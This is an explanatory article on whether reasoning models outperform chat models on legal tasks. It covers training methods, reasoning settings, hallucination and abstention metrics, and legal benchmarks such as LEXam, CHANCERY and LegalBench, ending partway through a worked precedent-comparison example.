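# Reasoning models and chat models on specialised professional tasks

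## What reasoning models are and how they differ from chat models

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by predicting which token is likely to come next. A chat model is a language model that its developer has tuned to follow instructions and answer directly. A reasoning model has had further training, mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. As a result, it writes out a long series of steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Reasoning models outscore chat models by wide margins in mathematics and programming. It is less clear whether they also do better at specialised professional work. Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts have to draw conclusions in several steps and get particular facts right, and a longer reasoning trace might improve a model's deductions but not its factual accuracy.

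Suppose a plaintiff in a United States federal court serves a complaint on a company on Friday 13 June 2025, and a user asks a model when the company must answer. A chat model might immediately reply 4 July 2025. A reasoning model might first write a trace that works through the rules. The company has 21 days, not counting the day of service, so day 21 is Friday 4 July. That is Independence Day, and a period that ends on a holiday or weekend runs on to the next working day. The 5th and 6th are a weekend, so the model answers Monday 7 July 2025, which is correct.

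The example is invented, and a good chat model may well get it right. The trace contains both facts (the 21 days, the holiday rule) and deduction (the counting). Writing out the steps lets the model work through the deduction, but does not by itself correct a wrong fact. Until December 2009 the federal rule allowed 20 days, and that number still appears in older legal writing. A model that recalls 20 days will count correctly to Thursday 3 July, which is the wrong deadline.

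### How developers make a chat model

The first stage of training is pretraining. The developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it better predicts each next token in a very large body of text. Most of what the model can later state about law or medicine comes from this stage. However, a pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question.

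In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the rest of the process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3, a pretrained model, to imitate such answers on about 13,000 prompts. This step is called instruction tuning. The contractors then ranked outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the tuned models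 made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Chat models are also trained with reinforcement learning. Their reward is a prediction of human approval, which is an imperfect guide to truth. A rater who does not check the calendar may well rank a fluent answer with the wrong deadline above a clumsy answer with the right one.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

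In reasoning training, the reward comes from a program that checks each answer against a known result, rather than from a prediction of what a person would like. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described it in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied it directly to a pretrained model, without instruction tuning, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

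1. The model receives a question with a known answer and produces 16 outputs. Sampling involves chance, so the outputs differ. Each consists of a trace, set off by markers, and a final answer.
2. A program scores every output. For a mathematics problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code against a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, goes to outputs that put the trace between its markers.
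3. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each output's reward with the rewards of the rest of its group. The result is the output's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less so. A cap limits how much any one update can gain by shifting an output's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

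The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where r_i is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. Suppose a group has eight outputs, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and two of the eight are correct. (Leave the format reward aside.) The mean is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct output then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Two lots of +1.73 balance six lots of −0.58, so the group sums to zero. These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the group size, eight; dividing by seven gives +1.62 and −0.54.

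A correct output gets a larger advantage when correct outputs are rare. If only one output in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. When all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to *RePO* (2025), this happens especially with questions that are far too easy or far too hard.

The training procedure checks the trace only for its format. DeepSeek tied the accuracy reward to the final answer alone, so a trace that misstates a rule and reaches the right answer by luck earns as much as a sound one. A wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn nothing for accuracy, so such training may encourage guessing. DeepSeek used these rewards for mathematics, code and logic, where answers can be checked. A compiler cannot test a legal memorandum, so any gain in legal work from this kind of training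 has to carry over from other subjects.

Within those subjects the gains were large. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either. The traces also mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and general question answering. For DeepSeek-R1, the model meant for users, the company therefore added conversational examples, a further round of fine-tuning on both reasoning and other material, and a final stage of reinforcement learning that brought back reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning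 plus reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe. Reasoning models on the market have usually had much of a chat model's training as well.

Researchers disagree about what the rewards add. On one view, they only sharpen the model, making it more likely to find on its first try good solutions that it could already produce sometimes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) followed a small open model through 13 checkpoints of this training and tested it on school arithmetic. First-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. With 256 tries per problem, the model already solved 94.5% of a sample of the problems early in training, and 96.9% at the end. These results fit the sharpening view, but they come from one small model on one easy task, and with 256 tries some correct answers may be luck. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which trained models found solutions that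 the base model did not. Neither side's evidence suggests that the training teaches a model much law. The training uses problems with checkable answers and contains few statutes or case reports.

### Prompting, training, effort and tools

People often run together four ways of getting more reasoning out of a language model. The deadline question helps to keep them apart.

Users can prompt a chat model to think step by step by adding that instruction to the question. This technique dates from 2022 and does not change the model's weights. The chat model writes out its count of the days as part of its answer, and may catch the holiday in the process. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison suggested thinking of the first reasoning models as a specialised extension of this technique.

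Training a model to reason changes its weights, and the model then produces a trace without being asked for one. In *HYPERTHINK*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2026) write the difference as probabilities. A model that answers directly draws its response r from p(r | q), the distribution of possible responses given the question q. A model in thinking mode first draws a trace c from p(c | q), then draws its response from p(r | c, q). Everything in the trace can therefore shape the answer, including a mistake such as a wrong figure of 20 days. Kim and colleagues add that the response can include worked steps in either mode, so a model with thinking mode off produces no trace but may still count the days in its response.

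Raising the reasoning effort makes the trace longer without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's developer guide to reasoning models lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", though few models offer them all, and says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The levels are not comparable across companies. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, switched on a light reasoning setting in five models and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, while Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. In some products, effort also affects what the model does outside the trace. In Claude Code, a programming assistant, a higher level makes the model read more files and verify more of its work, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*.

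Tools let a model act outside its own text, such as by searching the web or running a program. Retrieval, which matters most for law, fetches documents from a database or the web and gives them to the model with the question. A model with retrieval can fetch the current federal rule and replace a remembered 20 with 21. With only prompting, reasoning training or effort, the model has just the question and its weights to work from.

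A study that compares a chat model without tools to a reasoning model with web search changes two things, so a better score could come from either.

### From o1 to models that reason by default

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the first reasoning model to reach a wide public, on 12 September 2024. On the AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's chat model at the time, solved 12%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, o1 scored only slightly higher, at 90.8% against 88.0%. GPT-4o had little room to improve on MMLU, so the difference between the two tests is at most suggestive. When OpenAI asked people to choose between anonymous answers from GPT-4o and an early version of o1, they preferred the reasoning model by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language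 tasks.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released both the R1 model and its training method, so outsiders could study how such training works. By the end of February, Mistral and Meta were the only large developers without an official reasoning model (Willison, 2025, *24th February 2025*).

The release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same day prompted the remark. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) presented it as the first hybrid reasoning model on the market. Users can choose whether a hybrid model answers almost at once or writes a trace first. In thinking mode, it writes the trace. OpenAI offered this choice later. According to Microsoft's technical documentation page *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI reasoning model with a setting to turn reasoning off, and reasoning was off by default.

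By late 2026, however, the leading models reasoned by default, and several of the strongest offered no way to turn reasoning off. The table draws on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and the reasoning guide, the model line-up in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5*, an Anthropic migration guide, and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

| Developer | No off switch | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |
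| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Opus 5, at effort levels up to "high" |
| Google | Gemini 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning off by default |

A prompt instruction is a less reliable way to turn off reasoning than the switch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from writing a trace at medium effort or above. Many current models also adjust how much reasoning they write, and Anthropic says Claude may skip the trace for a simple query at medium effort.

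Whether a reasoning model beats a chat model has therefore largely become a question about settings. If a model's reasoning can be turned off, researchers can run the same weights with and without a reasoning trace. With most of the top models, they can only compare shorter traces with longer ones, and the effect of reasoning is hard to isolate without a run that has no trace.

Developers' advice distinguishes looking up a fact from solving a problem. Google recommends minimal or low thinking for retrieving a fact, such as where DeepMind was founded, and maximum thinking for advanced mathematics or coding. OpenAI lists fast information retrieval among the common uses of the "none" setting. This advice is largely about saving time and money, so it is weak evidence about whether a reasoning trace makes a recalled fact more accurate.

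### Knowledge, errors and abstentions

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (also called parameters) without looking anything up. A model draws on it when it produces the 21-day period unaided, but not when it reads the period in a document that a search tool fetched. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as the 20-day period or an invented court case. Ouyang and colleagues use the word differently, and their figures of 21% and 41% refer to information that was absent from the supplied text, some of which may have been true. An abstention is a reply that declines to answer, such as "I don't know".

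Two scores follow from these terms. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination ratio is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, with abstentions counting as neither right nor wrong. Suppose that a chat model and a reasoning model each answer the same 100 questions about court decisions, with these invented results:

| | Chat model | Reasoning model |
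|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 45 | 55 |
| Wrong answers | 15 | 40 |
| Abstentions | 40 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 45% | 55% |
| Hallucination ratio | 15% | 40% |

The reasoning model is more accurate than the chat model but also hallucinates far more, because it abstains less. It attempts 35 more questions, and gets 10 more right and 25 more wrong. If a study published only accuracy, the reasoning model would look better. Which model a law firm should want depends on how much harm an error does. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses k points, the chat model scores 45 − 15k and the reasoning model 55 − 40k, so they are equal at k = 0.4. In legal research, where a false citation can end up in a court filing, the penalty for an error is surely higher than that, so the chat model scores better.

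The error rate also depends on whether the denominator includes abstentions. Without them, it is 25% for the chat model (15 of 60 questions attempted) and 42% for the reasoning model (40 of 95).

The hallucination ratio also counts every wrong answer, whatever caused the error. It would count the chat model's answer of 4 July as a hallucination even if the model had learned both the 21-day period and the holiday rule and only failed to combine them. The ratio measures factual error most cleanly on questions that need a single fact and no reasoning.

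## How to compare them fairly, and what law exams show

A comparison isolates the effect of reasoning only if little else differs between the two sides. Researchers use four designs, listed here from best to worst at isolating that effect.

1. In a same-weights comparison, researchers give one hybrid model the same questions with thinking mode on and with it off. The model's parametric knowledge is identical in both runs.
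2. In a same-base comparison, they test two models that a developer built from one pretrained model, such as DeepSeek-R1 and the chat model DeepSeek-V3. Both started with the same knowledge, but each then had its own fine-tuning.
3. In a leaderboard comparison, they give one test to models with no known common base. The questions and the grading are the same, but the models may differ in age, size and training data.
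4. In a cross-study comparison, someone sets a score from one publication beside a score from another. Here even the questions and the grading can differ.

Same-weights and same-base comparisons are both matched, but they measure different things. A same-weights comparison turns off thinking mode, which removes the reasoning trace but leaves the reasoning training in place. That training may also have improved the model's direct answers, and a same-weights comparison would miss this improvement. A same-base comparison can include it, along with the effects of anything else the developer did to only one of the models.

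### What else can differ

A confounder is anything other than reasoning that could explain a difference in scores. The most common one is a newer base model. Studies often compare a recent reasoning model with an older chat model, and the recent model has usually had more training data, including newer law.

Answer length can also affect the comparison. A grader who gives a point for each legal issue may reward a long answer for raising more issues, while a token limit may cut off a reasoning model before it finishes. Step-by-step prompting can narrow the gap between a chat model and a reasoning model, and tools can widen it if only one model has them. A model judge (a language model that grades other models' answers) may favour models from its own developer.

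Even a same-weights comparison tends to understate the effect of reasoning if the model reasons about as much in both settings. In Madur's test of moral judgments, Gemini 3 Flash still reasoned a little at its lowest setting, "minimal", so the test compared minimal thinking with low thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced only 33-token traces with thinking on, so turning it on barely changed anything.

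Chance also affects the results, because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. Madur asked each of the five models the same 100 questions three times per setting. Within a single setting, the three verdicts differed on up to 7 questions. Turning on thinking changed the majority verdict on 1 to 9 questions, depending on the model, so some of those changes may be noise.

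### LEXam and its judges

LEXam (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because it contains both matched and unmatched pairs. Its 7,537 questions, in German and English, come from 340 exams set between 2016 and 2023 in 116 law courses at the University of Zurich. There are 2,841 open questions and 4,696 multiple-choice ones. Fan, Ni and colleagues kept 2,541 of the open questions for testing. Of those, 63% concern Swiss law and the rest international law or general subjects such as legal history.

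One open-ended exam question concerns a contract between A and B, who live in Switzerland, and C, who lives in France. The contract sends disputes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts, and B wants to start an arbitration against A. The task is to decide whether the Swiss Private International Law Act determines the validity of the arbitration clause. The professor's model answer begins with Article 176, which requires the arbitration to have its seat in Switzerland and at least one party to be domiciled abroad. Under a Swiss Federal Tribunal ruling, only the parties to the proceedings count, and A and B both live in Switzerland, so the Act does not apply.

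A reasoning model cited Article 193 instead, did not address where the parties lived, and concluded that the Act did apply. A language model used as a grader gave the answer 0.2 out of 1. The question requires both recall (of the article and the ruling) and deduction, and the reasoning model had already made a mistake in recall. Fan and colleagues supplied no statutes with the questions, so every model had to rely on what it had learned in training.

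The example also shows how a reference answer can become outdated. Since 2021, Article 176 has referred to the parties to the arbitration agreement. C is one of them and lives in France, so the professor's reason for excluding the Act no longer holds. Fan and colleagues warn that some of their reference answers may be out of date because the law has changed.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B each graded every open answer by comparing it with the professor's and giving a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The lowest of the three scores counted, which limits the effect when a model overrates answers from related models. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B overrated its own answers, and that both it and GPT-4o overrated answers from other models in their own families.

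To check the judges, three legal experts independently graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The experts' scores differed from one another by 1.95 points on average. Fan and colleagues then left out each expert in turn and compared that expert's score and the judges' score with the average of the other two experts. The judges' score was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers.

The judges can therefore stand in for a single expert, but the experts disagreed so much that this is a fairly easy standard to meet. A rule that gives every answer 3 out of 10 would have come closer than an expert about 51% of the time, while the judges did so 71% of the time. The check also used answers of very mixed quality, which are easy to tell apart. It did not test whether the judges treat reasoning models and chat models alike.

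### Open questions

GPT-5, a reasoning model, scored highest on the open questions, with 70.20 out of 100. The best chat model, GPT-4.1, scored 57.50. The DeepSeek models include two matched pairs: R1 and V3, which share a base model, and V3.2-reasoner and V3.2-chat, which DeepSeek's service offers as the thinking and non-thinking modes of one model.

Fan and colleagues give a standard error for each score, which measures how much the score would vary with a different sample of questions. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is

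SE = √(s₁² + s₂²)

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard errors. For R1 and V3 it is √(0.51² + 0.48²) = 0.70. A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance.

| Pair | Reasoning | Chat | Gap | SE of gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 | 70.20 | 57.50 | 12.70 | 0.65 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 55.91 | 52.53 | 3.38 | 0.70 | 4.8 |
| V3.2-reasoner and V3.2-chat | 56.53 | 55.99 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

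The first two gaps are well beyond noise, and the third is not.

However, this calculation is unpaired, so it ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions. A question that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. The proper standard error is √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. With a correlation above about 0.8, the V3.2 gap would exceed two standard errors. The difference would then be real, but at about half a point in a hundred it would hardly matter to a lawyer.

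Neither calculation allows for the choice of judge, which turns out to matter more. Here are the same two gaps as each judge scored them:

| Judge | R1 minus V3 | V3.2-reasoner minus V3.2-chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.43 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.34 | 0.05 |
| Lowest of the three | 3.38 | 0.54 |

All three judges scored R1 above V3, but GPT-4o's gap is more than six times the size of either other judge's. For the V3.2 pair, the combined gap is larger than any single judge's. This can happen because the lowest-score rule reduces a model's score more when the judges' scores for its answers differ, so the half-point lead may come from the rule.

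Token limits may have distorted some scores too. Fan and colleagues allowed reasoning models 8,192 tokens, including the reasoning trace, and chat models 4,096. Gemini-3-Pro-preview scored 55.38, 12 points below the older Gemini-2.5-Pro, and the small reasoning model GPT-5-nano scored 27.25, 16 points below the chat model GPT-4.1-nano. Gemini-3-Pro-preview and GPT-5-nano both had unusually large standard errors, which imply a standard deviation of about 32 points across questions, compared with 21 for GPT-5. This spread could have arisen if many answers ran out of tokens and scored zero, but other failures could also have caused it.

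The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 is much larger than the matched gaps. GPT-5 is a later model, and much of its lead may come from better general training. OpenAI's reasoning training may also work better on law than DeepSeek's. LEXam cannot rule this out because it has no matched OpenAI pair.

The task itself plausibly explains why the gaps in matched comparisons are small. A good exam answer identifies the issue, states the rule and applies it to the facts, so a chat model works through the problem as it writes one. Removing the reasoning trace therefore takes away less than it would in a mathematics contest, where the answer is a single number. Developers can also train a chat model on a reasoning model's answers, which would narrow the gap further.

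### Multiple-choice questions

In the multiple-choice questions, a model reads several legal statements and picks the option that correctly lists which of them are true. Fan and colleagues varied the number of options in 385 questions with five statements each, without changing the statements. Five statements can be true or false in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, so a question with 32 options lists every combination. With only four options, a model may be able to rule out the three wrong ones after settling one or two statements.

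| Options | Guessing | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Gap | Gap ÷ SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 57.54% | 58.57% | −1.03 | −0.3 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 44.11% | 36.07% | 8.04 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 36.94% | 28.92% | 8.02 | 2.4 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 24.93% | 16.03% | 8.90 | 3.1 |

R1 and V3 are level on questions with four options, but R1 leads by eight or nine points on questions with more options. A researcher who ran only the four-option test would conclude that reasoning made no difference.

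One explanation is that R1 judges each statement slightly better and that small advantages multiply. Suppose a model gets each statement right with probability p, independently of the others. With 32 options it must get all five right, so its accuracy is p⁵. R1's 24.93% then implies p = 0.757, and V3's 16.03% implies p = 0.693. A six-point difference per statement would become a nine-point difference over the whole question, which is over 50% more correct answers.

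This explanation cannot be complete. Fan and colleagues drew the wrong options at random. If each model judged the five statements and then picked whichever of the four options best fit its judgments, R1 should have scored about 62% and V3 about 52%. R1 scored lower and V3 higher. V3 seems to have benefited from having a short list of options, perhaps by comparing them or by guessing well. Fan and colleagues also suspect guessing and reliance on irrelevant cues. With 385 questions, part of the difference from the predicted scores could be chance.

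The gap is harder to interpret because every model was prompted to work through the facts, the issue, the rule and the application step by step, so V3 also reasoned in its answer. The test therefore compares step-by-step prompting alone with the same prompting plus a trained reasoning trace. It may understate the gap between a reasoning model and a chat model that answers directly.

With 32 options, reasoning models did not consistently outscore chat models either. The chat model GPT-4.1 scored 26.30%, slightly above R1, and the small reasoning model o3-mini scored 17.01%, about the same as V3.

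The main test with 16 options looks far more favourable to reasoning. GPT-5.2 scored 52.53%, while the best chat model, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 26.07%. But this is a leaderboard comparison, and Meta released the Llama model about a year before GPT-5.2 came out, so it would be a mistake to credit the whole 26-point gap to the reasoning trace.

### How far to trust a model judge

Other tests of model judges suggest that a good marking scheme helps more than reasoning does. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks in Chinese. Human annotators had confirmed which answer in each pair was better, and the judge had to pick it. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 86.85% of the time, and GPT-4o, one of the LEXam judges, was right 74.61% of the time. In a double-blind check on a small sample, the annotators agreed with one another about 80% of the time.

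Huang and colleagues also ran a matched comparison on a legal task by switching thinking on and off in five of the judges. Thinking raised the accuracy of four judges by 0.6 to 1.7 points and lowered Qwen3-8B's by 0.9. They conclude that thinking usually helps, but the standard error of each difference is 1.3 to 1.7 points on the unpaired calculation, so by that measure none of the five differences is clearly more than noise.

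Giving the judge a reference answer had a larger effect. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 86.85% to 91.81% and Qwen3-14B's from 77.84% to 86.14%. On the pairs that test legal knowledge, Qwen3-14B gained 2 points from thinking and 14 from the reference answer. When a judge lacks the relevant legal knowledge, a reference answer apparently helps more than longer thinking.

Studies of student exams also find that model judges do well with detailed guidance. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.93 between a model's grades and a human grader's when the model has a detailed rubric. In *GradeLegal* (2026), GPT-5 graded German case solutions using a sample solution and a rubric. On the public-law answers, its agreement with the experts reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.911, but there were only 16 of those answers. On this measure,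 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Agreement among the LEXam experts averaged 0.49 on the same measure.

Comparing models requires a judge that ranks them correctly. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that a model judge for the Greek bar exam scored 0.86 on a measure of how well it ordered pairs of systems, and a human annotator scored 0.85. Averaging over thousands of answers helps with ranking because it cancels out a judge's random errors, but it does not remove a consistent preference for one kind of answer. Such a preference may explain why GPT-4o and the other LEXam judges disagreed over R1.

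### Two leaderboard comparisons: CHANCERY and LegalBench

On one legal test, *CHANCERY* (Irwin, Kaz and colleagues, 2025), chat models beat reasoning models by a wide margin. The test has 502 yes-or-no questions about whether a proposed action is consistent with a company's charter. In one, a shareholder with 20% of Southwest Airlines proposes cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate all their votes on one candidate for the board. The charter forbids it, and changing the charter requires approval from 80% of the shareholders, so the answer is no.

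GPT-4o scored 75.2% and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 72.7%. Among the reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.5%, DeepSeek-R1 58.6% and QwQ-32B 55.4%. The 16.6-point gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 is more than five standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

The prompt may have affected the scores. GPT-4o and Llama reached these scores with instructions to output a single yes or no. Without the instructions, their scores fell to 29.1% and 22.1%. Random guessing would get about half of such questions right, so most of the fall must come from replies in the wrong format rather than worse legal analysis. Format problems could have lowered the reasoning models' scores as well.

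GPT-4o also had an advantage because Irwin and colleagues used it to help invent the scenarios. R1 scored only 27.6% on questions about anti-greenmail rules, which restrict buying out a hostile shareholder at a premium. That is so far below the 50% expected from guessing that R1 must have consistently departed from the answer key, whether because it misread the rule or because of the format or faults in the key. R1 also did worse on questions that needed several steps (58.1%) than on those that needed one (73.3%). The study included no matched chat model, so it cannot show whether R1's reasoning trace helped or hurt.

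LegalBench is a larger and older collection, with 162 tasks such as deciding whether a piece of evidence is hearsay. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranks 149 models on it. On 1 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 88.56%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The model in 38th place scored 84.07%.

This narrow spread shows that many models, including cheap ones, now do about equally well on short legal tasks. A Gemini 2.5 Pro version from March 2025 still scores 84.32%. Time spent is a poor guide to accuracy at this level: Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 87.26% with an average response time of about two seconds, while Grok 4.3 took nearly six minutes and scored 84.46%. (Response time also depends on hardware, so it is only a rough measure of reasoning.)

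Reasoning may still make a difference to legal work even though the top scores are close. Most of the models near the top are reasoning models, so the narrow spread is little evidence of how they would do without a reasoning trace. The remaining errors may also come from ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys, which reasoning would not fix.

Comparing the same model with and without thinking would be more useful. Three Claude models in the top 38 are labelled "Thinking", including Claude Opus 4.6 at 85.30%, but none of their non-thinking versions appears there. Either Vals AI did not test those versions or they scored below 84.07%, the cutoff for the top 38. If they scored below the cutoff, thinking raised Opus 4.6's score by at least 1.2 points.

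### Exams graded by law professors

TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that University of Maryland professors gave eight of their own final exams to o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at high reasoning effort. On the same curve as the students, o3 received three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B. Three semesters earlier, the chat model GPT-4-turbo would have received grades between B+ and D. This is a large improvement, but o3 is also much newer, and the professors left truly blind grading for a later round.

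Blind grading takes some work because a typed, polished answer can reveal that a model wrote it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) tested eight models on Thai bar exam questions, using one fixed prompt and no tools. The researchers copied the models' answers into the same booklets that the human candidates used and shuffled all 50 sets together. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a model.

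In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), five certified advocates compared answers by DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B with those of the top human candidate in an Indian advocates' exam, without knowing which was which. Blinding guards against the graders' prejudices but not against other confounders. For example, Gemma is a chat model, but it is also far smaller than R1 and comes from a different developer.

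In spring 2026 the Maryland professors repeated their experiment with GPT-5.5 at "xhigh", a higher effort setting than in the o3 test. According to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), GPT-5.5 received two A+s, five other grades in the A range and a B+. The professors saw no clear improvement over o3, though they caution that eight exams are a small sample. The grading curve also stops at A+, which leaves little room for improvement.

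o3's lowest grade, the B in administrative law, is probably the most informative. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a leading case on when courts should defer to government agencies. The decision was not in o3's training data, so o3 treated *Chevron* as good law, even with high reasoning effort.

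## Multi-step legal analysis, tested one step at a time

When o3 relied on *Chevron*, it failed at one step of the analysis: stating the current rule. Its B in administrative law does not show how well it handled the other steps, because an exam grade combines them all. To find out where a reasoning trace helps, researchers have to score each step separately.

### The steps of a legal analysis

American law schools teach the steps as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. In the deadline example, the issue is when the company must answer, the rule is 21 days with an extension for holidays, the application is the count, and the conclusion is 7 July. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar sequence for German law students, who name the provision to examine, define its elements, match the facts to each element and state the result. Each step depends on the ones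 before it, so a student who picks the wrong provision will apply the wrong rule, even if they apply it carefully.

Models are better at some steps of legal analysis than others. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 separate questions about each step of disputes over the right to water. The models picked the applicable rule 72% to 77% of the time, but the main type of violation only 47% to 71% of the time, depending on the wording. They did far worse on rule application (18% to 24%), but that task asked them to rank rules by authority and relevance, and Thais and colleagues concede that it barely tests application to the facts. This small pilot did not compare thinking with non-thinking models.

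Nagl and colleagues had 12 models write solutions to 581 published German exam cases. Their model judge flagged 541 of the 6,959 solutions for building the analysis on the wrong provision, and 10 for a short or missing application step. If the judge is right, these models almost never skip or shorten the application step, but they use the wrong provision in about 8% of solutions.

Common-law systems such as that of the United States add the step of comparing a case with precedents, because courts there generally follow earlier rulings on similar facts. A lawyer whose client would lose under a precedent therefore looks for a difference between the two cases that would justify a different result.

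### A precedent comparison by hand

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, split this comparison into three tasks. They used CATO, a 1990s model of American trade-secret law that reduces each case to a list of factors. A factor is a typical fact pattern that favours one side. For example, "the plaintiff took no security measures" favours the defendant.

CATO has 26 factors, which support or weaken 11 broader concerns, such as whether the defendant had notice that the information was confidential. These concerns bear on five legal issues, such as whether the parties had a confidential relationship. Each link in this hierarchy is either strong or weak.

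In Zhang and colleagues' example, a company sues a former employee for taking trade secrets. In the precedent, another company brought a similar claim and lost.

| Factor | Favours | Current case | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| F19: the plaintiff took no security measures | Defendant | Yes | Yes |
| F21: the defendant knew the information was confidential | Plaintiff | Yes | No |
| F23: the plaintiff waived confidentiality | Defendant | Yes | No |

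**Task 1: find the distinctions.** A distinction is a factor that makes the precedent a worse guide to the current case. Write F₁ for the set of factors in the current case and F₂ for the set in the precedent. A factor f is a distinction if either of these holds:

- f is in F₂ but not in F₁, and it favours the side that won the precedent.
- f is in F₁ but not in F₂, and it favours the side that lost the precedent.

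F19 is in both cases, so it is not a distinction. F21 is only in the current case and favours the plaintiff, the side that lost the precedent, so it is a distinction. F23 is also only in the current case, but it favours the defendant. It puts this defendant in a stronger position than the defendant who won the precedent, which is no reason to depart from that decision, so the answer is F21 alone.

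In Task 2, the model analyses one distinction, which now requires tracing links through the hierarchy. A path from a factor to a concern or issue is strong if every link in it is strong, and weak otherwise. An opposing factor in the same case blocks a weak path if it has a strong path of its own to the same concern or issue. A factor gives effective support if its path is strong, or weak but unblocked.

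A lawyer can emphasise a distinction if it effectively supports a concern or issue that has no effective support in the other case. The opponent can downplay it if it effectively supports a concern or issue that has alternative support in the other case. The same distinction can meet both conditions, because one factor may support several concerns.

F21 supports the concern about notice, which in turn supports the issue of a confidential relationship. In the example's hierarchy, F19 and F23 bear on a different concern, the plaintiff's efforts to keep the information secret, so they cannot block F21. The precedent contains nothing in the plaintiff's favour. The plaintiff's lawyer can therefore emphasise F21, and the defendant's lawyer cannot downplay it.

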